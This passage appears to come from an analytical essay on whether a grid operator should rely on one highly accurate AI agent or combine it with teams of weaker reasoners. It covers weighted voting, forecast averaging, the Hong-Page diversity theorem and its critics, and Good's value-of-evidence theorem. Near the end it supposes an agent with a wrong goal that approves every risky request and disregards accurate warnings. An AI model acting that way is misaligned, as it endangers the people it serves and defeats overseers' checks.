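The operator should therefore overrule the 99% agent only when the votes against it exceed the votes for it by at least four. Overruling the 99.9% agent, which has a weight of 6.907, requires a margin of five. That margin multiplies the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, compared with 999 for the agent's vote, so overruling the agent is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

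This is consistent with the earlier result that thirteen such reasoners are more accurate than the 99% agent, because the team's 99.3% is an average over one-sided and close votes, and most of its errors occur when it splits seven to six or eight to five. If thirteen reasoners reject a request by seven to six and the agent approves it, the agent is right 96.1% of the time. The margin is always odd with thirteen voters, so the team needs a vote of at least nine to four to overrule the agent.

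Combining the agent and the team produces far fewer errors than using either alone. If the operator follows the agent unless at least nine of the thirteen team members oppose it, the verdict is wrong on 0.12% of requests, compared with 0.70% for the team alone and 1% for the agent alone. The team overrules the agent on fewer than 1% of requests, and it is right in about 98% of those cases.

Even a small team can improve on the stronger agent's accuracy when combined with it. Three reasoners at 80% can never outweigh the 99% agent, so consulting them would not change any verdict. Four can overrule it if they all disagree with it, which raises the combined accuracy to about 99.25%. In the original example, with an agent at 95% and three reasoners at 90%, the best rule is to follow the agent unless all three disagree with it. That combination is right 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for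 the three alone.

These thresholds assume that approval and rejection are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that each reasoner is equally accurate on safe and dangerous requests. If 19 of every 20 requests are safe, the operator should add ln 19 = 2.944 to the approval side, which is slightly more than the combined weight of two votes from 80% accurate reasoners. An operator who considers one kind of error worse than the other can also require more than a majority.

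### Averaging numerical estimates

Some decisions depend on a number rather than a verdict. Suppose three forecasters estimate how hot the transmission line will get under the extra load, and the operator uses their average. A simple identity relates the accuracy of that average to the accuracy of the individual forecasters.

Call the true temperature t, each forecast v and the average forecast V. A forecaster's error, v − t, is the forecaster's distance from the group, v − V, plus the group's own error, V − t. Squaring this sum gives three terms:

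(v − t)² = (v − V)² + (V − t)² + 2(v − V)(V − t)

The last term disappears when we average over the forecasters, because their distances above and below V cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numerical estimates, and also for weighted averages if the weights add up to one.

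The spread is never negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever their forecasts differ. This is true on every occasion and does not require independent errors. But the identity does not guarantee that the group will match or beat its best member, as two sets of forecasts show. In both, the line actually reaches 80°C.

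| Forecasts (°C) | Squared errors | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 83, 89 | 36, 9, 81 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 81, 87, 93 | 1, 49, 169 | 73 | 24 | 49 |

In the first row, the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, and their average, 82°C, is closer to it than even the best single forecast. In the second row, all three forecasts are too high. Their average, 87°C, is closer to the truth than the typical forecast but much further from it than the forecast of 81°C. An operator who knew in advance which forecaster would be best would have done better to use that forecast than to average all three.

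The identity also explains why disagreement is useful only up to a point. Adding a forecaster with wild estimates increases both the spread and the average error, so the group becomes more accurate only if the spread grows more.

If the forecasters err independently and have no bias, averaging n of them divides their expected squared error by n. Suppose a single agent is typically off by 2°C and each weaker forecaster by 6°C. Their squared errors are 4 and 36, so the average of nine weaker forecasters matches the agent. If the weaker forecasters also share a bias of 3°C, it adds 9 to the group's squared error however many there are, so no number of them will match the agent.

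### Where the accuracy figures come from

All these calculations assume the reasoners' accuracy is known, but the operator has to estimate it. The most direct way is to count how many past cases each reasoner judged correctly. If there is no such record, Shapley and Grofman suggest that colleagues could rate one another's competence and combine the ratings. The operator can also count how often each reasoner agrees with the majority. Grofman and colleagues point out that this method lets a teacher mark a true-or-false exam without an answer key.

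Reasoners can be scored without an answer key because an accurate majority can stand in for the truth. The majority of thirteen 80% reasoners is right 99.3% of the time, so an outside reasoner at 80% would agree with it on 79.6% of cases, and an agent at 99% on 98.3%. But the method depends heavily on independence. If most members share a mistaken belief, anyone else who holds it will look accurate, and the one member who knows better will look incompetent. Personal ratings can go wrong in the same way. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert, and a judge who is often wrong would favour experts who make the same mistakes.

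Small errors in the estimates can reverse the choice between agent and team. If the operator believes each of the thirteen reasoners is right 80% of the time but the true figure is 75%, the majority is right on 97.6% of requests instead of 99.3%. That is worse than the 99% agent, and the team would need nineteen members to beat it.

Estimated weights are especially unreliable when they are based on few test cases. A reasoner who is right on k of m test cases has estimated odds of k/(m − k), so one who makes no mistakes gets an infinite weight and decides every question alone. An 80% reasoner has about an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten by luck, and in a team of thirteen such reasoners, the chance that at least one does so is 77%. If two members with perfect scores disagree, the rule gives no answer.

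*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a correction that starts from a prior belief about each reasoner's accuracy and updates it with the test results. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is considered equally likely before testing, a reasoner that gets k of m cases right has a weight of ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A perfect score on ten cases then gives a weight of ln 11, the same as for a reasoner known to be right 91.7% of the time. An agent that is right on 99 of 100 cases gets ln 50 instead of ln 99, so overruling it takes a margin of three 80% reasoners rather than four.

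Berend and Kontorovich also simulated five experts with randomly drawn accuracies and compared several ways to set the weights from test results. The uncorrected log-odds weights did better than a cruder rule, which weights each expert by how far its score exceeds 50%, only after about 60 test cases per expert. The corrected weights did better than both throughout. The comparison somewhat favoured the corrected weights, because their prior matched the distribution from which the simulation drew the experts' accuracies. An operator whose reasoners are all fairly good could start from a more optimistic prior, but would have to justify it.

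The strongest reasoner's vote is the hardest to weight accurately because it makes so few errors. Berend and Kontorovich prove that uncorrected weights will probably be close to the ideal ones if each expert has had enough test cases to make a good number of errors. An 80% reasoner makes about twenty errors in 100 cases, while an agent at 99.9% needs about 20,000 cases to make as many. Their other guarantee does not require these errors and allows infinite weights, but it gives no estimate of the chance of a wrong verdict if the group's test results fall short of a set threshold. Precision matters because an increase in the agent's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds as much weight as 1.7 of the weaker reasoners' votes. If the agent makes no errors in 100 tests, the operator still cannot confidently rule out an accuracy of 97%, at which a margin of three votes among the weaker reasoners would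 be enough to overrule it. Supporting a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without an error.

An operator without thousands of test cases could set an upper limit on any one reasoner's weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) studies weights with upper and lower limits and random errors, because the ideal weights can cause problems in practice. It concludes that even these noisy weights can compensate for almost any mix of incompetent voters, provided that more competent voters tend to get more weight. For the grid operator, a limit equal to the weight of three 80% reasoners would let four of them overrule the agent, however good its record looked. But if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, siding with the four when they all disagree with it would be a mistake in about four cases out of five.

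## Judging whether different methods will find what the best reasoner misses

Voting helps only if somebody has already proposed the right answer, and sometimes the grid operator has no good option yet. Before risking the old line, the operator could look for another way to supply the city, such as switching other lines in or out, starting a small power station, or paying a factory to close for the evening. These measures can be combined in thousands of ways. The single agent may settle for a mediocre combination because its search method never leads to a better one, and a weaker reasoner who searches differently might find one.

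### Searching and judging

In a *judgement*, a reasoner chooses between given answers, such as approving or rejecting a request, while in a *search* it has to find a good answer among very many possible ones. *When diversity in voting trumps ability* (Karge, 2025) notes that discussions of diversity and ability typically use one of three frameworks: search problems, deliberation and voting. Results from one framework may not hold in another.

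One member's good idea is more likely to help a team when the team is searching for a solution than when it is voting on a judgment. If one of nine reasoners finds a better switching plan, the others can confirm that it is better by simulating the network, then adopt it. But they may outvote a lone member who sees that a request is dangerous. A team can therefore benefit in a search from members who are usually wrong, as long as checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

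Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. But in problem solving, Page argues in *Making the Difference*, teams gain because their members combine different tools, which can achieve more together than separately.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument for diversity in search comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They consider a large population of people looking for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person has a method for improving on whatever solution they start from, and each sometimes gets stuck, but wherever one person gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else can make progress. Hong and Page prove that under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals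 in a very large population search in much the same way, so they get stuck in the same places.

Formally, X is a finite set of solutions, and V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. Only one solution, x*, has the value 1. A solver is a function φ (phi) that turns a starting point x into a stopping point φ(x). The stopping point is never worse than the start, and a solver who starts again from its own stopping point stays there. A solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points:

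ability of φ = sum of ν(x) × V(φ(x)), for every x in X

Here ν(x) is the probability of starting at x, which is above zero for every solution and the same for every solver. The population must meet three conditions:

- *Difficulty*: for every solver φ, there is some starting point x from which it fails to reach the best solution, so φ(x) ≠ x*.
- *Diversity*: for every solution x other than x*, there is some solver φ that does not stop there, so φ(x) ≠ x.
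- *Uniqueness*: one solver has a higher ability than all the others.

Solvers can work together in any way, as long as the group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck. In a relay, for example, each solver takes over where the previous one stopped, and they continue until nobody can improve the solution.

Suppose solvers are drawn at random from the population, and each draw has some chance of picking any solver, including one already drawn. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ solvers drawn this way perform better together than the best N₁ from a separate draw of N.

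The proof has two parts. First, if m is the chance of drawing the rarest solver, the chance that n random solvers all get stuck at a particular solution short of x* is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a large enough random group almost certainly finds x* from every starting point. Second, if N is much larger than N₁, the draw of N contains more than N₁ copies of the single best solver, so the "best group" consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one copy, which the difficulty condition guarantees will sometimes fail.

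### Two weaker solvers and a better one

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. Suppose the solutions are switching plans A, B, C and D, which cover 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the city's shortfall, and that a search is equally likely to start from any of them. The table lists where each solver stops.

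| Starting plan | Best solver | Weaker solver 1 | Weaker solver 2 | Both weaker solvers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B | C | D |
| B | B | C | B | C | D |
| C | D | C | C | C | D |
| D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Average shortfall covered | 75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 81.25% | 100% |

Starting from plan A, the best solver gets as far as B and stops. Weaker solver 1 cannot improve on A, but weaker solver 2 can move from A to B, and solver 1 can then move from B to C. Together they get further than the best solver. A second copy of the best solver would not have helped, because it would also have stopped at B.

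Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver cannot outperform that solver in this example. That is true if only plan D counts as success, since the best solver reaches D from two starting points and the weaker pair from only one. But the pair does better on average value, which is the measure the theorem uses. The best solver therefore suits an operator who needs to cover the whole shortfall, and the pair suits one for whom every extra percentage point helps, though either operator would do better still with all three solvers.

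### The computer experiment

Hong and Page also tested their idea in a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver was an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 checks the point 1 step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 4 points ahead of its current position, then 11, then 1 again, and it stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

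They scored every solver by its average stopping value over all 2,000 starting points. They then compared a relay team of the highest scorers with a relay team of random solvers, and averaged the results over 50 trials:

| Size of team | Largest step | Team of the best | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team outperformed the team of the best solvers in every setting. Its lead shrank when the teams grew from 10 to 20, because a larger team of the best solvers has to include more varied ones.

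In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best scored 93.2 as a team, and ten random solvers scored 94.7. Using a team instead of one solver therefore mattered much more than how Hong and Page chose its members. The random team was more varied, and its members' average individual score was only about 1.5 points lower, so the experiment doesn't test a team whose members are far weaker than the agent they compete with.

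### Thompson's objections and the replies

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because solutions can tie. Suppose two solutions tie for second place and some solvers move back and forth between them. Somebody can always make a move, so the population meets the diversity condition, but nobody reaches a better solution. The theorem must also require that no two solutions have the same value.

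With that correction, Thompson considers the theorem little more than a restatement of its conditions. Those conditions guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best solver alone sometimes fails, so the full group must do better. The random draws make this harder to see. Suppose there are six different solvers and each draw is the roll of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six (the chance of missing one is about 1 in 1,500), and 10,000 rolls will almost certainly include the best solver more than fifty times. The theorem then compares a group containing every solver with fifty copies of the best one. Human teams are different, because an employer cannot hire the same applicant fifty times, and ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would.

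Hong and Page had already accepted part of this. They attribute the identical copies to the simplified, finite version of their theorem, and report that in a more general version the best solvers become similar rather than identical. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn replies that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. The problem with ties is easy to repair. The charge of triviality is harder to answer, but a simple theorem can still draw attention to a possibility that employers overlook. The theorem cannot justify Page's remark, which Thompson quotes from his 2007 book, that the superiority of diversity over ability is as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

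Thompson also objected that the theorem does not explain the experiment, because the simulated solvers do not meet the diversity condition. Every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point is within reach. With steps of up to 20 on a circle of 2,000 points, the highest point is within reach about 1% of the time. She is right, but her objection also supports Hong and Page's broader claim, since random teams did better even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

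Thompson's last major objection was that the random teams won because they were random, not because they were diverse. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. When Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Kuehn considered her discussion of randomness the valuable part of her critique.

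Grim, Singer and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They used a fixed rule to build teams that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones. Hong and Page's measure had missed this kind of diversity because it compares lists position by position, so it counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Ten lists can differ in every position while using only 10 of 20 possible step sizes, whereas ten random lists use about 16 on average. The random teams therefore seem to have won because they had more ways to continue when one member got stuck.

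### Romaniega's objections

Romaniega takes the charge of triviality further by removing the random draws and the copies. The remaining group contains the best solver and someone who can improve on that solver's answer in at least one case, and nobody in the group ever makes an answer worse. Such a group obviously outperforms the best solver alone.

He also shows that the conditions imply more than Hong and Page claimed. A large enough random group not only beats the best solver but always finds the perfect solution, and its members all agree on it. Real committees don't do this, which suggests that real problems and people don't meet the conditions. One unrealistic condition is that every solver values every solution the same and never mistakes a worse one for a better one. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* likewise criticises the theorem for relying on an "oracle assumption",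 in which an oracle in effect tells every solver which of two solutions is better, because this underestimates how complex political problems are.

Romaniega also disputes the assumption that copies of a solver achieve no more than the original. A hundred copies of a great mathematician would presumably divide the work, and one mathematician with more time would get further. If copies can help each other, Hong and Page's conclusion no longer follows. This matters particularly for AI, because attempts by the same model often differ.

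The best performers also don't have to be alike. Romaniega constructs a case in which two solvers tie for first place but get stuck at different points. Together they always find the best solution, so no group can beat them. Hong and Page exclude this case with the uniqueness condition, and an exact tie would be rare. But the operator can only estimate ability, so several solvers may appear equally good. Choosing two of them with different weaknesses would then combine ability with diversity.

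Romaniega wrote after Kuehn and Singer had replied to Thompson, and he presents his paper partly as an answer to them. Kuehn's complaint about how critics treat mathematics in social science could apply to Romaniega too, since a simple model can still be useful. Singer's defence holds up better against these objections because it concerns the experiment, while they concern the theorem. Neither defence shows that the theorem's conditions hold in any real organisation.

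### Regular and irregular problems

Grim and colleagues first repeated the experiment on 1,000 random circles with teams of nine. The random teams averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the teams of the best solvers, and won 97.6% of the time. On one circle, the nine best solvers used only five of the twelve step sizes between them, while nine random solvers would use about eleven.

They then asked whether the best solvers deserved to be called experts. On a random circle, the value of one point gives no information about its neighbours, so a list of steps that works well on one circle has no advantage on the next. For example, the step sizes 4 and 12 appeared in every top list on one circle and in none on another. The "best" solvers were mainly lucky, whereas we expect an expert to also do well on new problems in the same field.

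Grim and colleagues created more regular problems by giving random values to only some points and connecting them with straight lines. The average distance between these points is the smoothing factor, and a higher factor means longer, gentler slopes. Lists that did well on one circle now tended to do well on others. Lists containing the step size 1, which is good for climbing a slope, did consistently well, and so did lists containing 12, which can jump across a dip.

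On these smoother circles, teams of the best performers did slightly better than random teams once the smoothing factor rose above about 4. At a factor of 6, they scored 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random teams regained the lead when solvers could take longer steps. At a factor of 8, this happened once solvers could take steps of up to 24, and in general random teams did better when the longest step was at least about three times the smoothing factor. Random selection also tended to work better than choosing the best performers when teams were large, and worse when they were small.

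So the operator should ask whether past success predicts future success on this kind of problem. Switching plans for the same network are probably similar from one evening to the next, so a reasoner who found good plans all winter has shown skill. If a different reasoner does best on each problem, the latest success may have been luck, and a variety of methods is worth more. The exact crossover point has no practical use, because nobody can measure the smoothing factor of an electricity grid. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, goes further and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models cannot provide reliable evidence of when it does.

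### Why the theorem does not apply to an approval

Weymark (2014), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, proves that no group can meet the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. Suppose the right choice is to reject the request. Solvers never move to a worse solution, so a solver who starts from rejection stays there. The difficulty condition requires every solver to fail from some starting point, so every solver who starts from approval must stay there. But the diversity condition requires at least one solver to move away from approval, so the two conditions contradict each other.

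The theorem therefore gives the operator no reason to prefer a diverse team for approving or rejecting a request. Other arguments might, including the calculations about independent votes. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2026) points out that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that deliberate over yes-or-no questions. He proposes a separate model for such cases.

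The operator can still turn part of the judgement into a search by having each reasoner look for a specific defect that the others can check, such as an overdue repair. Only one reasoner has to find a defect, but a search that finds none does not show that the line is sound.

### Whether the theorem reaches a superintelligence

Hong and Page assume, but do not prove, that every solver sometimes fails. Their theorem therefore cannot show that a solver who always finds the best solution is impossible. If such a solver exists, a team can at most equal it. Thompson points to one in Hong and Page's own experiment. An algorithm that checks all 2,000 points and picks the highest does better than any team that sometimes stops at a lower one.

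The experiment limited each solver to three step sizes, so none could do this. A solver that could use all twelve would get stuck only where a team covering all twelve would. The experiment therefore compares teams with individuals who each know only a few methods, whereas a superintelligence might know every team member's methods and some others.

For very hard problems, however, the assumption that every solver sometimes fails is plausible. If a grid has 100 switches that can each be open or closed, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible plans, and an agent that checked a billion billion plans per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A superintelligence could instead use regularities in the network to rule out most plans without checking them, and for some enormous problems that is enough to find the best solution with certainty. But a completely irregular problem has no regularities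 to use, so intelligence gives no advantage over checking as many candidate solutions as possible. Most difficult problems probably lie between these extremes, so even a superintelligence may often stop at a good solution that is not the best.

To be useful, a team must also have someone who can improve on the solution at which the superintelligence stopped, and this becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows. Amateurs showed that such help is possible when they recognised the trap that beat superhuman Go programs. But the theorem assumes that it is always available and gives no way to estimate how often it is.

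The theorem also gives little reason to replace a superintelligence with weaker reasoners, because its random groups succeed by growing until they contain every solver they need, usually including the best one. The more natural lesson is to let weaker reasoners try to improve on the superintelligence's answer, as long as someone can verify the improvement.

### Diverse groups of AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo apply this research to AI and expect three benefits from a group of agents that think differently. One is that the group can search more widely, because an approach that gets one agent stuck may not get another stuck. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA that Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, could develop into the double helix.

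A diverse group may also take longer to agree on a wrong answer. For decades, doctors debated whether excess stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. Early studies favoured acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for a bacterial cause. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a more uniform community might have abandoned the correct hypothesis altogether. Similarly, in a simulation from Wu's *Better than best* (2024), groups whose members adopted a random solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

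The remaining benefit is a division of labour between cautious and bold researchers. A researcher who stays close to the evidence is reliable but rarely makes a great leap, while one who pursues unlikely ideas is often wrong. Singer and Garzino Demo consider it exceptionally hard for one investigator to do both well. A community can do both by having different members take each approach, as when most engineers remained cautious about powered flight while the Wright brothers tried it.

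The ulcer case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Dissent kept a good idea alive, but a large community of experts with different methods still mostly followed a wrong one for thirty years. We cannot know what a single superintelligent researcher would have done with the same studies. It might have dismissed bacteria as a cause in 1954, noticed the flaw in that year's study, or kept putting a little effort into the less likely hypothesis. The other historical cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often diverse communities pursued many approaches and found nothing.

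Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Hong and Page's theorem, which they take to show that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard enough problems. Singer's earlier work with Grim supports a more limited claim, because groups of genuine experts did better on smoother problems. The two positions are compatible if the deepest scientific problems are highly irregular. Singer and Garzino Demo describe complex problems as full of promising solutions that lead nowhere, but they don't measure how irregular real research problems are.

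They argue that the benefits come from the structure of hard problems, so it should not matter whether the solvers are human, but they report no experiment with AI agents. They add that AI agents avoid the personal conflicts that make diverse human teams difficult to run, and that computers can explore many approaches in parallel at a modest cost. These predictions are reasonable, but they depend on the agents getting stuck in different places. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 among recent models, which is a reason to doubt that they will, although Chen measured answers to test questions rather than progress in an open-ended search.

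Most of their argument concerns discovery over months or years, where a research community can discard its failed attempts. The grid operator cannot undo the damage if a line burns out, and the city cannot wait for a long debate on a cold evening, although a short delay may be worthwhile if it lets someone inspect the line. Wider search is the benefit that applies best to the grid, since the operator can collect bold proposals from everyone and still apply a cautious test before acting on any of them.

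### Measuring what the single agent misses

The operator can test directly whether weaker reasoners can improve on the agent's answers, without settling the dispute over the theorem. For each of 100 past evenings, the operator can give every weaker reasoner the agent's final switching plan and ask for a better one. A network simulation then checks each proposal. If the weaker reasoners improve 12 of the 100 plans, the operator should also note by how much, since twelve trivial savings may not justify the effort.

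If weaker reasoners improve twelve of the superintelligent agent's 100 plans, the improvements could come from their different methods or from the extra computing time. To separate the two, the agent needs a second attempt at the same 100 plans, with as much computing time as the weaker reasoners used together. If it improves nine of the twelve by itself, extra effort accounts for those nine and different methods for only the other three. If it improves none of them, the weaker reasoners are finding something it misses.

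If the team improves none of the 100 plans, it could still be capable of improving up to about 3% of plans like these. The test also works only where the operator can tell which of two plans is better. The operator can usually do that by simulating a familiar network, but a plan that depends on how a new type of battery behaves in freezing weather may look better in the simulation and fail in the city.

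## Testing whether one agent can do the team's work by itself

If the agent can find most of the weaker reasoners' improvements on a second attempt, the operator may not need those reasoners. The strongest argument for the single agent is that, given everything the team members know, it can carry out the team's procedure internally by working out each member's opinion, counting the votes and adopting the result. It will then be right exactly as often as the team. If it knows a better way to use the same information, it can use that instead, so on average it should do at least as well.

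### The simulation argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a version of this for language models. Let C be everything the single agent can read, and let M be the messages that the members of a team write after reading C. The team reaches its verdict from M by some rule. An agent that reads C can produce the same messages with the same probabilities and apply the same rule, so its verdicts have the same chance of being wrong. It can also choose any other rule. If Pₑ is the lowest error probability that a reasoner can achieve with given information, then

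Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) discussed when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. An infrared camera that shows a joint's exact temperature is better in this sense than a report that says only "hot" or "normal", because anyone with the reading could write the report, but nobody could recover the reading from the report. Economists call the report a *garbling* of the reading. As Kosenko (2021) states the result, everyone who maximises expected utility prefers source A to source B exactly when B is a garbling of A. If the engineer has seen something that the agent has not, neither one's information is a garbling of the other's, and the theorem does not rank them.

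I. J. Good (1967), in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, proved that an agent should never expect free evidence to make its decisions worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of it by Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey. An agent that sees the evidence can choose the best action for each possible result, instead of having to choose one action for all of them. It could still choose the same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse.

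Suppose that 5% of the operator's requests are dangerous, that a burnt-out line is a loss of 100 units, and that rejecting any request is a loss of 10. Approving everything loses 5 units per request on average, so an agent without further evidence approves. A colleague who is right 90% of the time now offers a free opinion. The colleague objects to 14% of requests, and about a third of those are dangerous, so the agent rejects all 14%. Only 0.6% of the remaining requests are dangerous, so the agent approves them. The average loss falls from 5 units to 1.9. If a rejection were a loss of 40 units instead of 10, the agent would approve even after an objection, and the opinion would make no difference.

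Good's theorem therefore implies that the agent should listen to its colleagues whenever listening uses no time or other resources. The theorem supports giving one agent the final decision, but not dismissing the people who supply the evidence.

The whole argument also assumes that the members can pass on what they know, and that the agent has sound prior beliefs, the right goal, and enough computation to use that knowledge.

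### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners fail because they cannot collect the knowledge they need. Much of this knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. It is scattered among many people, goes out of date quickly, and rarely enters statistics. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people who have this local knowledge and let them learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. For example, if a mine closes and the price of tin rises, a manufacturer will use less tin without having to know about the closure.

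Some knowledge about the grid is of this kind too. An engineer may have noticed last month that one joint hums in wet weather but never written it down, because no form has a place for it. A more intelligent agent cannot deduce the hum from records that omit it. Cheap microphones and cameras would let the operator collect more of this knowledge than a planner could in 1945, but somebody must first suspect that the sound matters.

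When team members can pass on what they know, giving all of it to one agent can work far better than discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, choose between four candidates. Four facts that every copy saw favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts favoured the right one, but each of the five copies saw only two of them. After discussion, the team chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and processed about one thirtieth as much text. All five copies mentioned both of their extra facts in only 6% of cases. The task was artificial and the model was weak, so better teams may share their evidence more reliably.

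The agent also needs the members' evidence, not only their conclusions. For example, a lamp might have three switches, each of which turns it on or off when flipped, and three engineers might each know the position of a different switch. Even two of them together couldn't tell whether the lamp is on, so a vote among the three would be worthless. One agent that received all three reports would always be right.

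If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point about the stock market, which combines traders' knowledge far more powerfully than a majority vote would. The essay offers the market as a real example of something smarter than any human across a broad domain. This example is awkward for defenders of a single agent, because the market's accuracy comes from thousands of separate people who profit by correcting one another. It still shows that a good way of combining knowledge can leave individuals with almost nothing to add.

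### Whether capability comes from design or content

In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, a 2008 exchange of blog posts, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. One issue was how much knowledge and skill a single agent would have to collect. Yudkowsky emphasised the design of a mind. He argued that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the Moon, so a few insights into how minds work might give one system an enormous lead. Hanson thought that capability comes mostly from *content*, the vast number of separate facts, tools and skills that many people develop and trade. He thought no single project would produce more than a small part of it.

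If Yudkowsky is right, a well-designed agent could work out for itself much of what a team knows, whereas if Hanson is right, it has to get that knowledge from others. Language models give each side some support. They depend on text by millions of people, as Hanson would expect, but one company can train a single model on nearly all of it. Written content therefore gives a team less of an advantage than it once did. The team still has an advantage in content that only one member has, such as what the engineer knows about the humming joint.

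### Limited computation

Tran and Kiela's proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models overlook facts in long or confusing files, and the proof allows a team to do better than an agent with this flaw. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B, an open model, on questions that require linking four facts. A single agent answered in one pass, while a "team" of calls to the same model split each question into steps and passed notes along. Both had at most 1,000 tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). The single agent did better when random words replaced 30% of the text, but the team was clearly better at 70%. The single agent stayed ahead when the researchers only added irrelevant sentences.

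Since the team used the same model throughout, its advantage on the damaged text came from dividing the work, and one agent could divide its own work in the same way. The result is still a reason for the operator not to hand an agent a huge file full of errors and expect it to do as well as the proof allows. The proof also doesn't account for the amount of computation needed. An agent that simulates nine colleagues has to do all of their thinking itself, and consulting actual colleagues may take less computation.

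### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Good's theorem measures the value of evidence by the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. In the example above, the agent expected the colleague's opinion to reduce the average loss from 5 units to 1.9. Suppose the colleague is really right only 40% of the time. The agent will reject 59% of requests, most of them safe, and still approve 60% of the dangerous ones. The average loss rises to 8.9, so the agent would have done better to ignore the free opinion.

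An agent can also start out so confident that it learns too slowly from evidence. Suppose it assigns a 0.01% probability to a request being dangerous, when the true figure is 5%. An objection from a colleague who is right 90% of the time raises its estimate only to 0.09%. This agent would need four such objections to reject the request, while an agent with the right starting belief would need one. On a team, a member with different starting beliefs might have stopped the request at once. Good's theorem also requires exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not hold for agents who have only a range of probabilities, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

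The argument also fails if the agent has the wrong goal. If the agent values the line at 8 units instead of 100, it will approve every request, because it considers a burnt-out line a smaller loss than a rejection. Even a perfectly accurate warning would not change its decision. Simulating the team would help only if the agent followed the simulated verdict instead of its own preference, and an agent with this goal has no reason to do that.

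### Critics that share the agent's gaps

An agent that simulates its colleagues may also simulate them badly. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a model criticising itself draws on the same probability distribution that produced the error. If its training data omitted a chemical interaction, the chemist it simulates will usually miss that interaction too. They make the same argument about "mixture of experts" models, which send different pieces of text to different parts of one network, because those parts are trained together towards one objective and so acquire the same blind spots.

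Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to get more variety. The simplest is to make a model's output more random. The second is to prompt one copy of the model to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The third, which gives the most variety, is to use agents with different training data or architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the errors of these agents to overlap least.

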